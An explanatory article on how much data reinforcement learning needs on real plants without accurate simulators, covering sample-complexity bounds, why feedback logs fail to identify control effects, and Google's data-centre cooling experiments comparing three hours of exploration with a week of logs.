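# Reinforcement learning on real systems without an accurate simulator: how much data it needs and where the data comes from

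## Why learning by trial on a real system is expensive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by acting on it, observing the result and adjusting its later actions. Programs trained this way play Atari games and Go at a superhuman level, and engineers have applied the method to robots, cars, heating networks and data-centre cooling. Outside games, its main practical difficulty is the amount of data it needs. Most of its algorithms need millions of interactions to achieve even usable control, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field. A computer model of the task can often supply that many in hours, but a working plant may take years, and some of the trials waste energy or break equipment.

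### States, actions, rewards and values

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard description in full. This description divides time into steps. At each step the controller observes the *state* of the system, which at a cooling plant means the water temperatures, the weather outside and the load on the servers. It chooses an *action*, such as a fan speed. It then receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result (a high number for low energy use, say), and the system moves to a new state. A *sample* is a record of one step, made up of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The controller's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. If the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history, the problem is a *Markov decision process*,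 which most of the theory assumes.

Actions can pay off late. Charging a heat store at night costs money at once and saves it the next afternoon, so a controller that looked only at the immediate reward would never do it. Many algorithms therefore learn a *value function*, written Q, which predicts the total future reward that follows from an action in a state:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

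Here π is the policy that the controller follows after the action *a*, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number a little below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, interprets γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is called the *effective horizon*. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours at one step every five minutes.

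Learning consists of correcting the predictions. The simplest method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and changes one entry after each sample:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the table predicts 60 for running the fans at half speed on a warm afternoon. The controller tries it, receives a reward of 0.5 and arrives in a state *s′* whose best entry is 62. The sample implies a value of 0.5 + 0.99 × 62 = 61.88. With a step size α of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to about 60.19. Any single outcome is partly chance, so each correction has to be small and each entry needs many visits. As François-Lavet and colleagues explain, the proof that the table ends up correct requires the controller to keep trying every action in every state. In larger problems, a neural network replaces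 the table and carries over what it learns in one state to similar ones, but the controller still has to try actions. Taking actions to learn their effects, rather than because they look best, is called *exploration*.

### What a simulator supplies

A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. It runs as fast as the computer allows, and a thousand copies can run side by side. A disastrous action harms nothing real, and the user can reset the simulator to any starting state.

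A simulator can supply driving experience much faster than a real car can. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained simulated drivers from scratch on a single graphics processor, and within a day the drivers had nearly solved a training set of thousands of traffic scenes. On 10,000 new scenes, they reached their goal 99.8% of the time and crashed or left the road less than 0.8% of the time. Policies from another simulator, Gigaflow, have gone more than 3 million simulated kilometres between such incidents, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). A real car averaging 50 km/h day and night would take almost seven years to cover that distance once. Gazi and colleagues make a similar point about the program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It could crash any number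 of times during training, and it competed in the same game it had trained in.

Many systems have no accurate simulator. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) explains that some are too complex to model properly, such as data-centre cooling plants and the handling of soft objects. Others are too varied, such as a robot arm that may have to assemble so many different objects that modelling each separately would be impractical. The learner must therefore explore and collect its data on the real system, so it cannot rely on huge data sets or ignore safety during training.

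In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) examined a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a storage tank. They list several obstacles to modelling plants like it. Manufacturers often do not disclose how their components' built-in controllers work. The equations combine slow heat flows with abrupt switching, which makes the simulation slow. Machines also lose efficiency, owners add components and energy tariffs change, so someone has to revise the model and train again.

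The Darmstadt engineers had a simulator with parameters fitted to measurements, and in a two-day check it matched the real consumption of gas and electricity to within 5 or 6%. In the simulator, the learned policy had a lower operating cost than the plant's existing rules, at 7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the real network it cost slightly more than the rules, at 8.6 against 8.3 cents, and fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 kelvin, against 1.1 for the rules. The cost difference may be noise, because each real test lasted only three days and the two started from different conditions, but the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss. Researchers call this drop in performance between simulator and real system the *sim-to-real gap*. Because of it, a *digital twin*, a simulator that reproduces one particular plant, does not remove the need for real data.

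### Nine challenges and their bearing on data

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine ways real systems differ from the simulated tasks used in most research. Two are explicitly about data, and five more raise the number of samples a learner needs or limit the samples it can get. The other two, specifying the reward and explaining the policy, are mostly unrelated to data.

| Challenge | Bearing on data |
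|---|---|
| Training from fixed logs of an earlier controller | The logs cap the number of samples and the range of actions in them |
| Learning on the real system from limited samples | Every new sample has a price |
| Large, continuous ranges of states and actions | There are more combinations to try |
| Safety constraints | Some informative trials are off limits |
| Hidden or changing conditions | States that look alike behave differently, and old samples go out of date |
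| Unclear or conflicting rewards | Little direct effect |
| Operators' wish for explanations | Little direct effect |
| Decisions in real time | The system cannot run faster than the clock to produce more data |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | It is harder to match a result to the action that caused it |

The number of possible actions matters less than how they relate to one another. According to the same paper, millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones, because the learner has to sample each unrelated action separately. For example, learning to choose among a thousand fan speeds is easier than learning to choose among 200 different drugs.

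### What a real sample costs

The most obvious problem is the time each trial takes. A cooling plant takes minutes to respond to a new setting, and a faster computer can't shorten that. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention systems that make one decision an hour and others, in advertising or drug therapy, where a single step or its reward can take months.

While the learner explores, the system also runs worse than it could. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, a longer treatment of the same nine challenges, put a number on this loss. They count the episodes K that pass before a policy settles at the level of the best known one, whose average reward per episode is R*, and add up the shortfall:

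$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{R^{*}}\left[K R^{*} - \sum_{i=0}^{K} R_i\right]$$

A regret of 200 means that learning lost as much reward as 200 episodes of good control would have earned. Researchers trained two leading algorithms for 30,000 episodes on each of four simulated machines, including a pole on a cart and a walking humanoid. Lost reward does no physical harm in a simulation, but in a plant it means wasted electricity. Operators therefore allow little exploration, so the data are nearly uniform and have poor *coverage*, meaning they span only a small part of the possible states and actions. A thousand near-identical samples provide little more information than a hundred.

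Exploration can also damage the system. A robot that explores carelessly can collide, fall or overload its joints, and machines also wear out in less visible ways. Frequent starts age the heat and power units in Darmstadt, so their manufacturer specifies a mean run of at least three hours. In simulation, the policy that Lademann and colleagues studied cut the mean run from 15.6 hours under the old rules to 4.4, and it met the limit with the help of a block on early shutdowns that the engineers had built in. The system can also be a person, as with the phone apps Gazi and colleagues discuss, which learn when to send health prompts. A user annoyed by badly timed experiments may delete the app, which also ends the data collection.

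Much of the speed of modern reinforcement learning comes from running hundreds or thousands of copies of a task at once. This is usually impossible with a real plant, such as a particular chiller hall, because it is the only one of its kind. Where copies do exist, as with robot arms, running them in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of samples the method needs.

Finally, a real system cannot be reset. An engineer cannot return a building to two o'clock on Tuesday to see what a different fan speed would have done. This makes learning harder, because the learner never sees two actions tried from exactly the same state. It also makes testing harder. The Darmstadt group could not give its two controllers the same starting temperatures and had to devise normalised measures to compare them. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts research in which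 the learner has endless access to a simulator with the older engineering problem of adaptive control, in which "you get one go".

### Rewards subject to limits

Operators rarely want the highest reward at any price. They want the lowest energy bill that keeps the servers below a certain temperature. The usual mathematical form for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*:

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^{k}(\pi) \le V_k, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

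R(π) is the cumulative reward of the policy π. Each $C^k$ adds up one kind of cost or violation, and $V_k$ is the highest value of $C^k$ the operator will accept. In Darmstadt, R could be the negative of the running cost, and $C^1$ could count the steps on which the buffer tank's temperature leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), with $V_1$ set to zero. The total may be a sum to the end of the task, a discounted sum or an average.

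One can instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, as the Darmstadt engineers did. Someone must then decide how many cents a degree of shortfall is worth, and if the penalty is too small, the policy saves money by delivering water that is too cold. A related approach, the budgeted process, learns a policy for each possible value of the limit $V_k$, so the operator can see the trade-off before choosing one.

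Constraints make the shortage of data worse. A well-run plant almost never breaks its limits, so its logs contain few examples of what happens near them. Often the limits aren't even written down, because operators take them for granted. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that some methods aim to respect the limits throughout training, while others break them during training and respect them only in the finished policy. Methods of the second kind do no harm in a simulator, but they can't be used on a plant that must keep running.

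A backup controller gives partial protection. In Darmstadt, the old rules take over whenever the tank leaves its range and hand control back when it returns. In their 2020 study, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that a learned policy without information about the limits may come to depend on such a backup, repeatedly hitting the limit because the backup always steps in. They recommend counting violations separately for each constraint, both during and after training.

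### Two measures and a loop

How is one to compare learning methods when data are the scarce resource? Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose two measures. The first is a measure of *sample efficiency*, the size of the smallest data set D from which a method reaches a required performance:

$$J^{\text{eff}} = \min |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad R(\text{Train}(D)) > R_{\min}$$

Train(D) is the policy the method produces from D, R is the reward this policy earns, and $R_{\min}$ is the reward the operator requires. The amount of data needed depends heavily on $R_{\min}$. A method may match the existing controller after a week of data but need years of data to achieve the last few per cent of savings.

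The other measure is the *warm start*, the performance on the first day in control of a policy that has learned only from existing records:

$$J^{\text{start}} = R(\text{Train}(D_{\pi_B}))$$

The *behaviour policy* $\pi_B$ is the earlier controller or human operator whose actions produced the *logged data* $D_{\pi_B}$. Whether a project goes ahead often depends on the warm start from this data, because the owner of a plant will usually hand over control only to a policy that meets some minimum level of performance on the first day.

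Both measures belong to a procedure for learning in batches, which goes as follows:

1. The behaviour policy runs the system, and the operator keeps the logs.
2. The learner trains a first policy, π₀, on those logs.
3. π₀ runs the system for a fixed number of steps and produces its own log.
4. The learner trains π₁ on the new log, π₁ takes over, and the cycle repeats.

The loop can use any training method that accepts recorded data, and each round can train on all the logs collected so far. With one step every five minutes and a new policy every day, each round adds 288 samples.

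Repeating the steps adds data and also corrects errors in the policy's estimates. Suppose that the old controller always kept the fans between 40 and 60% of full speed. The logs then contain no data at 90%, and the value that π₀ assigns to that speed is a guess. If the guess is too high, π₀ will try 90%, the new log will record the disappointing result, and π₁ will have a better estimate. *Offline reinforcement learning*, which stops after step 2 and makes no new trials, never gets that correction. Getting it means running the live plant badly for a while, so a careful operator first uses data gathered by another policy to estimate how well the new one would do. This is *off-policy evaluation*, and it becomes less reliable the more the two policies differ.

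Gazi and colleagues describe a slower version of the same cycle, in which people analyse the data between deployments and may redesign the state, the actions or the reward. They consider this necessary because conditions change from one deployment to the next. In health apps, the technology and the users change within a few years, so logs from the previous deployment no longer fully represent the current users.

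### How long a million samples take

At one sample every five minutes, a system produces 288 samples a day. A million samples, a modest number for research in simulation, would take 3,472 days, or about nine and a half years. The Darmstadt controller acts every 180 seconds, so it would need 5.7 years. In either case, the plant would have new equipment and tariffs before the learner finished.

A million is only a rule of thumb from practice. Theory gives a bound for the worst case. Take a problem with S states and A actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and no structure, so that what happens in one state reveals nothing about any other. To find a policy whose value falls short of the best by no more than ε, a learner needs a number of samples of the order of

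$$N \approx \frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \varepsilon^2}$$

The factor SA appears because each pair of state and action needs its own samples. Let H be the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is also the largest possible value, and suppose the learner draws n samples of each pair. An average of n draws from a range of width H is off by about H/√n. If that error recurred on each of H steps, the total would be H²/√n, and keeping it below ε would take n ≈ H⁴/ε². But outcomes cannot swing across their full range at every step of the same run, so the variances along a run add up to about H² rather than H³, which reduces the requirement to n ≈ H³/ε².

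Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, derived this order for estimating Q. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to finding a good policy at any accuracy, including the coarse levels that matter when data are scarce.

Now put in numbers: 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99. Values then run from 0 to 100, and an error ε of 10 is a tolerant requirement. The formula gives

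$$N \approx \frac{1{,}000 \times 10}{0.01^3 \times 10^2} = 10^8$$

That is 100 million samples, or 10,000 for each of the 10,000 pairs. At 288 samples a day, collecting them would take about 950 years. If γ is raised so that the horizon covers a week of five-minute steps, and the error is still a tenth of the scale, the count rises to about 2 billion.

This figure is an order of magnitude, not a guarantee. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled the bound up to constant factors for learners that fix in advance how many samples to draw from each pair. Their theorem includes a logarithm and a constant of 37², so for the example above, with a 5% chance of failure, it guarantees success only after about 2 trillion samples. Constants that large mostly reflect slack in the proof. The bound is also optimistic, because it assumes that the learner can request a sample from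 any state. This is possible in a simulator, but on a real plant the learner can only sample operation at full load on a hot afternoon when the plant is in those conditions.

### Why real systems need fewer

Physical systems are more regular than the worst case, in which the effect of a fan speed at 21 °C is unrelated to its effect at 20 °C. Heat flows in proportion to differences in temperature, similar states behave alike, and a few quantities account for most of the system's behaviour.

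*Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (Yang and Wang, 2019) shows that if the probabilities of the next state are linear in K known features of the current state and action, K replaces SA in the bound, however many states there are. With 20 features, the example needs about 200,000 samples, which take a little under two years to collect instead of 950. However, someone has to supply features that capture the dynamics, and errors in them carry through to the policy.

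Knowing the form of the equations helps far more. Recht tested several methods on a mass that a controller pushes along a line. The mass's next position and velocity are linear functions of the current ones and the force. Ten samples were enough to estimate the equations to three digits and compute a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient, a popular method that adjusts the policy directly without a model, needed thousands of times as many. This is partly because fitting a model uses every component of the next state, while a method that uses only rewards gets at most one number per step.

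Many problems also require less lookahead than their length suggests. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) computed Q for a purely random policy on 155 benchmark tasks with some randomness added. In more than half of the tasks, choosing the action with the highest Q earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Looking several more steps ahead solved many of the others, and standard algorithms also tended to succeed on these tasks. The data needed then grows with the short lookahead rather than the full length of the task. It is doubtful that a plant with a large heat store belongs in this group, since the reward for charging the store arrives many hours later.

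Using a system's known structure reduces the data a learner needs, but errors in estimating the model can still be dangerous. Recht also built a toy version of data-centre cooling, with three heat sources that warm one another and grow about 1% hotter at each step if nothing cools them. With little data, a learner may estimate the growth factor as 0.99 when it is really 1.01. The source then appears to cool by itself, so the controller gives it too little cooling and the temperature climbs without limit. Controllers that treated the estimated equations as exact often failed this way. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) had proposed estimating the model's likely error along with the model itself, then designing a controller that works for every system within that margin. In Recht's test, this method kept the temperatures stable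 far more reliably, though it performed slightly worse. Methods that learned without a model still had no good controller after ten times as much data.

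## A Google server floor: three hours of exploration against a week of logs

Recht's three heat sources are a simplified version of the cooling problem on Google's server floors. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that randomly varied the fans and water valves on one floor for three hours, fitted a linear model to the measurements and then used the model to run the cooling. The team also fitted a model of the same form to a week of logs from the floor's existing controllers. The logs held 56 times as much data, but cooling the floor with the model fitted to them cost more.

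### The floor and its existing controllers

Many dozens of air-handling units cool the floor. Each one takes in hot air from behind the servers, blows it across pipes of chilled water and returns it to the cold aisles in front of them. A controller adjusts each unit's fan speed and water valve. It has to keep the temperature in the cold aisles, and the difference in air pressure that drives cool air through the servers, near their targets, or *setpoints*. The floor costs least to run when both are close to their upper limits and the units use as little fan power and water as possible.

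Each unit had its own *PID controller*, the standard industrial feedback controller, which corrects an error according to its size, accumulated sum and rate of change. Engineers had tuned them by hand. Each controller regulated the pressure at nearby sensors and the temperature of the air leaving its unit. The temperature in the aisle matters more, but it responds slowly and depends on several units. Because the controllers worked independently, some units could be nearly idle while others ran at full capacity, and another layer of software rebalanced them using rules of thumb. Setting up cooling for a new floor this way typically took weeks.

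### How the program learned and controlled

The program works in steps of 30 seconds. Its model predicts the next temperatures and pressures as a weighted sum of recent measurements:

$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1]$$

Here *x* contains the temperatures and pressures, and *u* the fan speeds and valve openings. The vector *d* contains the power the servers draw and the temperature of the arriving water, which are disturbances the controller cannot influence. The matrices A, B and C hold the weights the program has to learn. Five steps cover two and a half minutes, long enough to show whether a temperature is rising or falling.

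Three hours would be far too short to learn the weights without further assumptions. Suppose the floor has 50 units, with four measurements and two controls each. Every prediction depends on 300 quantities at each of five past steps, so it has 1,500 weights, while three hours provide only 360 steps. Lazic and colleagues used the layout of the room to reduce the number of weights. In their model, the temperature of the air leaving a unit depends only on that unit's own measurements and controls, which leaves about 21 weights. The pressure at a sensor depends on fans in at most the five closest aisles. The layout also repeats, so units in similar positions can share weights. If all 50 units share them, three hours yield 18,000 records for those 21 weights.

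The program started with a model that predicts no change at all, and it gathered data by moving each fan and valve in a random walk:

$$u[t+1] = \max\left(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u[t] + v)\right), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

Each setting follows a random walk within a safe range, moving by at most Δ per step because large jumps can wear out the hardware. A random walk suits a slow system because its small moves accumulate. After 15 minutes a setting has typically drifted about three times Δ from its starting point, far enough and long enough for the air to respond. Independent random changes of the same size around a fixed setting would mostly average out before the temperature changed.

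After every step, the program updated the weights by *recursive least squares*, which shifts them in proportion to the prediction error without refitting all the past data. The program kept learning after exploration ended, but only from samples where the prediction was off by more than twice its usual error. Otherwise, hours of nearly identical data from steady operation would have outweighed the varied data from the first three hours.

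To choose its actions, the program used *model-predictive control* (MPC), which repeats three operations every 30 seconds:

1. It searches for the sequence of fan and valve settings over the next L steps that has the lowest predicted cost.
2. It applies only the first settings in that sequence.
3. It measures the result, discards the rest of the plan and searches again.

The cost to be minimised is

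$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{i}\left[\sum_{s} q_s\left(x_i^s[\tau] - x_{\text{sp}}^s\right)^2 + \sum_{c} r_c\left(u_i^c[\tau] - u_{\min}^c\right)^2\right]$$

For every unit *i* and future step τ, the first term penalises distance from the setpoints, and the second penalises running fans and valves above their minimum. The weights $q_s$ and $r_c$ set the balance between them. Each search adjusts about 1,200 numbers and treats server load and water temperature as constant. Replanning at every step corrects part of the error from this simplification and from the model. The method needs no value function because it adds up the predicted costs over a short horizon.

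### Three sets of training data

Lazic and colleagues trained three models and let each control the floor for about a day. The *exploration model* learned from the three hours of random walks. The *log model* learned from the week of PID logs. The *greedy model* learned from three hours in which the program always applied the settings that were best according to its current estimates, and so never explored.

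Average cost over each full test, in the units of the cost formula, was 115.9 for the exploration model, 116.6 for the log model and 139.9 for the greedy model. These averages are hard to compare because conditions differed from day to day and the controllers did not hold their setpoints equally well. All three kept temperatures and pressures close to target most of the time, but the log model had the largest errors. The researchers therefore compared only records in which the temperature was within 0.25 °C of its setpoint and the pressure was similarly close, and they sorted these by water temperature and server load.

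| Arriving water | Server load | Exploration model (3 hours) | Log model (1 week) | Greedy model (3 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All matched records | | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The exploration model was cheapest in every row. Its advantage over the log model ranged from about 11% in the easiest conditions to 3% in the hardest. The comparison favors the log model because it excludes records in which a model missed a target, which made up 23% of the log model's records and 14% of the exploration model's.

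A published NIPS review of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) points out that the water was warmer during the greedy model's test, which makes cooling harder. About three quarters of that model's matched records had water above 20.5 °C, against 38% for the exploration model. If the greedy model had been tested under the table's four conditions in the same proportions as the exploration model, its average cost would have been roughly 137 instead of 140. Differences within each temperature band could still matter, but they would have to be very large to explain a gap of 27%.

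The 7% gap between the exploration model and the log model is less certain, because Lazic and colleagues tested each model only once, for about a day on one floor, and give no margin of error. But even if the true difference is zero, a week of logs would have been no more useful than three hours of experiment.

### The result against the PID controllers

In a separate test, the exploration model did the PID controllers' task, with the same setpoints for the air leaving each unit. Lazic and colleagues compared one day of its control with a week of PID control. At matched temperatures and pressures, the average cost was 116.7 for the model and 142.2 for the PID controllers, a reduction of 18%. Most of the advantage came at high server loads. With warm water and loads above 70%, the model's cost was 128.7, against 187.8 for the PID controllers. With cool water and low loads, the PID controllers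 were cheaper, at 95.3 against 106.4. The PID controllers also held the temperature setpoint more closely.

The saving in dollars was smaller, because the cost formula squares the fan and valve settings and so exaggerates the benefit of avoiding high ones. On the PID controllers' own task, cooling with the exploration model cost 94% as much as with the PID controllers. When the model regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly, cooling cost 90.7% as much. A better estimate of the saving on cooling the server floor is therefore about 9%, part of which comes from a change of target that would have been difficult for independent PID controllers.

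### Why feedback logs can hide the effect of an action

A simple example shows how a week of data can contain so little information. Let *x* be the number of degrees by which an aisle exceeds its setpoint, and let *u* be the heat the cooling system adds, which is negative when it cools. The excess one step later is

$$x' = a x + b u$$

The existing controller cools in proportion to the excess, so u = −kx on every line of the log. Substituting this gives

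$$x' = (a - bk)\,x$$

The log therefore determines only *a* − *bk*, not *a* or *b* separately. If the true values are *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, and the controller uses *k* = 0.4, the log shows the excess shrinking to 0.7 of its size at every step. A false model with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0 fits the log perfectly, yet it implies that the aisle cools by itself and that the control does nothing. A model with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5 also fits perfectly, but it implies that cooling makes the aisle hotter. Every model with *a* = 0.7 + 0.4*b* fits equally well, and a longer log does not rule out any of them.

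Least squares breaks down on such data for the same reason. To find *a* and *b*, it has to invert the matrix

$$\sum_t \begin{pmatrix} x_t^2 & x_t u_t \\ x_t u_t & u_t^2 \end{pmatrix} = \left(\sum_t x_t^2\right)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -k \\ -k & k^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose determinant is proportional to k² − k² = 0, so it has no inverse. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), a survey, proves the same for systems with any number of states and controls under a fixed linear feedback rule.

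A planner that uses the false model with b = 0 switches the cooling off, because in that model cooling adds cost and has no benefit. In the example, this only slows the recovery: after five steps, 59% of the excess remains instead of 17%. But suppose a = 1.05, so that the aisle heats up unless something cools it, and the old controller used k = 0.7. The log again shows a factor of 0.7, and the same false model fits. Without cooling, the excess would now grow by 5% a step.

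At each step, a real PID controller changes its output by a fixed combination of its last three errors, rather than just multiplying the current error by a constant. Google's model takes the last five steps as input, which covers nearly everything in that rule, so almost the same ambiguity arises. Lazic and colleagues suspected a specific form of it. The controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the arriving water, so a model could predict the air temperature well from the water temperature alone, without learning how the valve affects it.

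The log does show that the old controller works. With a new gain k′, a model from the family above predicts x′ = [0.7 + b(0.4 − k′)]x, which depends on the unknown *b* unless k′ is 0.4. Without outside knowledge of *b*, the old controller is the only one that the log proves stable. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that noise-free data too poor to identify a linear system can still be enough to find a controller that stabilises it, but that finding the controller with the lowest quadratic cost takes essentially as much information as identifying the system.

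Physical knowledge rules out some models, such as one in which chilled water heats a room. *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) uses this knowledge to fix the sign of the control's effect in a model of buildings, and estimates the size of the effect from one to three days of deliberate variation in the control. Its simulated tests also show that a model can forecast temperatures well but predict the effects of control badly. In a heating season in Chicago, a physical model fitted to ordinary operating data forecast room temperatures with a typical error of 0.76 °C, slightly better than Wang's method at 0.82 °C, but its error in predicting the effect of a changed setpoint was nearly twice that of Wang's method. During cooling in Phoenix, a model of the same kind predicted the correct direction of the effect only 1% of the time.

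### Variation that does not depend on the state

The remedy is to add a random amount η to each action, so that u = −kx + η. With *w* for the random disturbances, the system becomes

$$x' = (a - bk)\,x + b\,\eta + w$$

Because η is independent of *x*, any relation between η and the next temperature must come from *b*. After *n* steps, the typical error in the estimate of *b* is about

$$\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_\eta \sqrt{n}}$$

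where σ_w and σ_η are the typical sizes of the disturbance and of the added variation. If the two are equal, the 360 steps of a three-hour experiment determine *b* to within about 0.05, a tenth of its true value in the example. If the independent variation is ten times smaller, the same accuracy takes 100 times as many steps, and a week of logs provides only 56 times as many. Lazic and colleagues do not report how much independent variation their logs contained, but a shortage of this size would be enough to cancel the advantage of a whole week.

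Control engineers call the general requirement *persistence of excitation*, which means the inputs must keep varying in enough different ways for the data to determine every parameter. For a noise-free system with *n* state variables and *m* controls, the exact condition is that the matrix of recorded states and actions has rank *n* + *m*. In the example the rank should be 2, but it is 1 because every action is −0.4 times the state. A valve under feedback may therefore move all day without producing data that can separate its effect from the effect of the state.

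The idea comes from Åström and Bohlin's *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (1966). As the title suggests, ordinary logs can sometimes satisfy it. A log becomes more informative when operators change setpoints, override the controller by hand or switch between tunings. This probably explains why Google's log model was only somewhat worse rather than useless.

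Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, found a similar mixture in simulated houses with heat pumps. They gave 21 days of ordinary operating data to Chronos-2, a large neural network trained to continue time series of any kind. It forecast room temperatures accurately, but its forecast barely changed when they altered the planned heating. A simple linear model recovered a significant part of the effect of heating from the same data. Larger variation in the heating improved the network's estimate of this effect. Longer records without deliberate variation made its forecasts more accurate but did not improve the estimate.

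The greedy model's poor result has a related cause. Its strategy, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*, is to act at every step as if the current estimates were exact. As the estimates settle, the actions settle into a fixed feedback rule, and the new data carry no more information about *b* than the PID logs did. A wrong estimate can then persist indefinitely. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) identifies an exception for problems in which the cost formula does not penalize actions. In the example, the best controller would then use k = a/b = 1.8, which removes the excess in one step. Data collected under that controller reveal only the ratio a/b, which is all the controller needs. The exception does not apply to Google's system, because its cost formula penalizes fan speed and water.

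### Exploring without overheating the servers

To keep exploration safe, the published method limits the size of each step and keeps each control within a safe range. Lazic and colleagues chose that range from the historical logs, so the logs were useful even though they were poor training data. For a floor without logs, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier, more formal method for the same application. It starts from one action known to be safe, such as running the fans and water at very high rates. It then calculates how far the controls can move from that action before any model that fits the data predicts a temperature above the limit. As data accumulate, fewer models fit, so the range of safe actions grows.

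Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated air-handling unit derived from a Google data centre. After 20,000 steps, exploring around several safe actions had reduced the model's error to about 0.2%, compared with 0.4% for exploring around a single one. Those steps would take almost seven days on one real unit, although many units exploring at once would need much less time. The guarantee also requires a fairly accurate model. In this simulation, once the possible error exceeded about 2%, the method allowed only the original safe action. A learner that starts with almost no information therefore cannot begin with this guarantee, and the fixed ranges on the real floor were a practical substitute.

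Other buildings may allow even less exploration, because office workers tolerate brief temperature swings less well than servers do. *Very Exciting* (2026), a study of transferable building models, reports that the usual test signal for buildings switches the heating on and off in a pseudo-random pattern. *BuilDyn* (2026) presents a tool that generates such data in simulation, on the grounds that occupied buildings often rule out these experiments.

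### Conditions that the three hours did not include

The NIPS reviewers liked the experiment but found little new in the method. One noted that Zhou and colleagues had already combined random exploration with model-predictive control in a data centre in 2012, using adjustable floor vents and air-conditioning units. The same reviewer thought it "seems obvious" that logs from a steady controller would be too uniform to learn from. The principle was decades old, but the measured comparison on a commercial floor was valuable because many later projects had only logs. Another reviewer wanted a comparison with DeepMind's earlier work at Google, which adjusted water temperatures in the cooling plant rather than fans and valves on the floor.

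A third reviewer asked whether historical data could help a working data centre change over from PID control. The experiment leaves this question partly unanswered, because none of the three models was trained on both logs and exploration data. Using both might have worked better than using either alone, since the logs covered a week of changing loads and the exploration showed the effects of the controls.

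A more serious limit is that the tests covered a narrow range of conditions. The incoming water was mostly between 20 and 21 °C, and the servers mostly drew between 65 and 85% of their maximum power. The floor's true behaviour is not linear, so a linear model that works within these ranges may fail outside them. Lazic and colleagues propose a mixture of linear models for different conditions. They also considered a neural network but expected it to need more than a few hours of exploration and to be harder to plan with. More accurate predictions would not guarantee better control. *Very Exciting* describes a comparison in which a linear model controlled a building best even though its predictions were slightly worse than the other models'.

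Three hours is also too short to include a heat wave, a failed chiller or the slow ageing of the equipment. The program resumes learning when its predictions fail, so it would detect some of these changes, but by then it would be collecting data under feedback again. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that a long-running system may need further rounds of exploration for rare conditions, but they did not test this. Random changes to the fans and valves would also be most dangerous in those conditions.

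## Google's cooling plants and two commercial buildings: a policy improved every day on the live plant

A controller that keeps learning for months while it runs a plant will eventually encounter the rare conditions that three hours of exploration miss. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built such controllers, first for the plants that supply data centres with chilled water and later for two commercial buildings. The first version only recommended actions.

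### From advice to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory system. Thousands of sensors had already recorded temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. Engineers used these records to train an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each learn the same task separately. The ensemble predicted the building's future *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so engineers could check whether a recommended action would break a limit.

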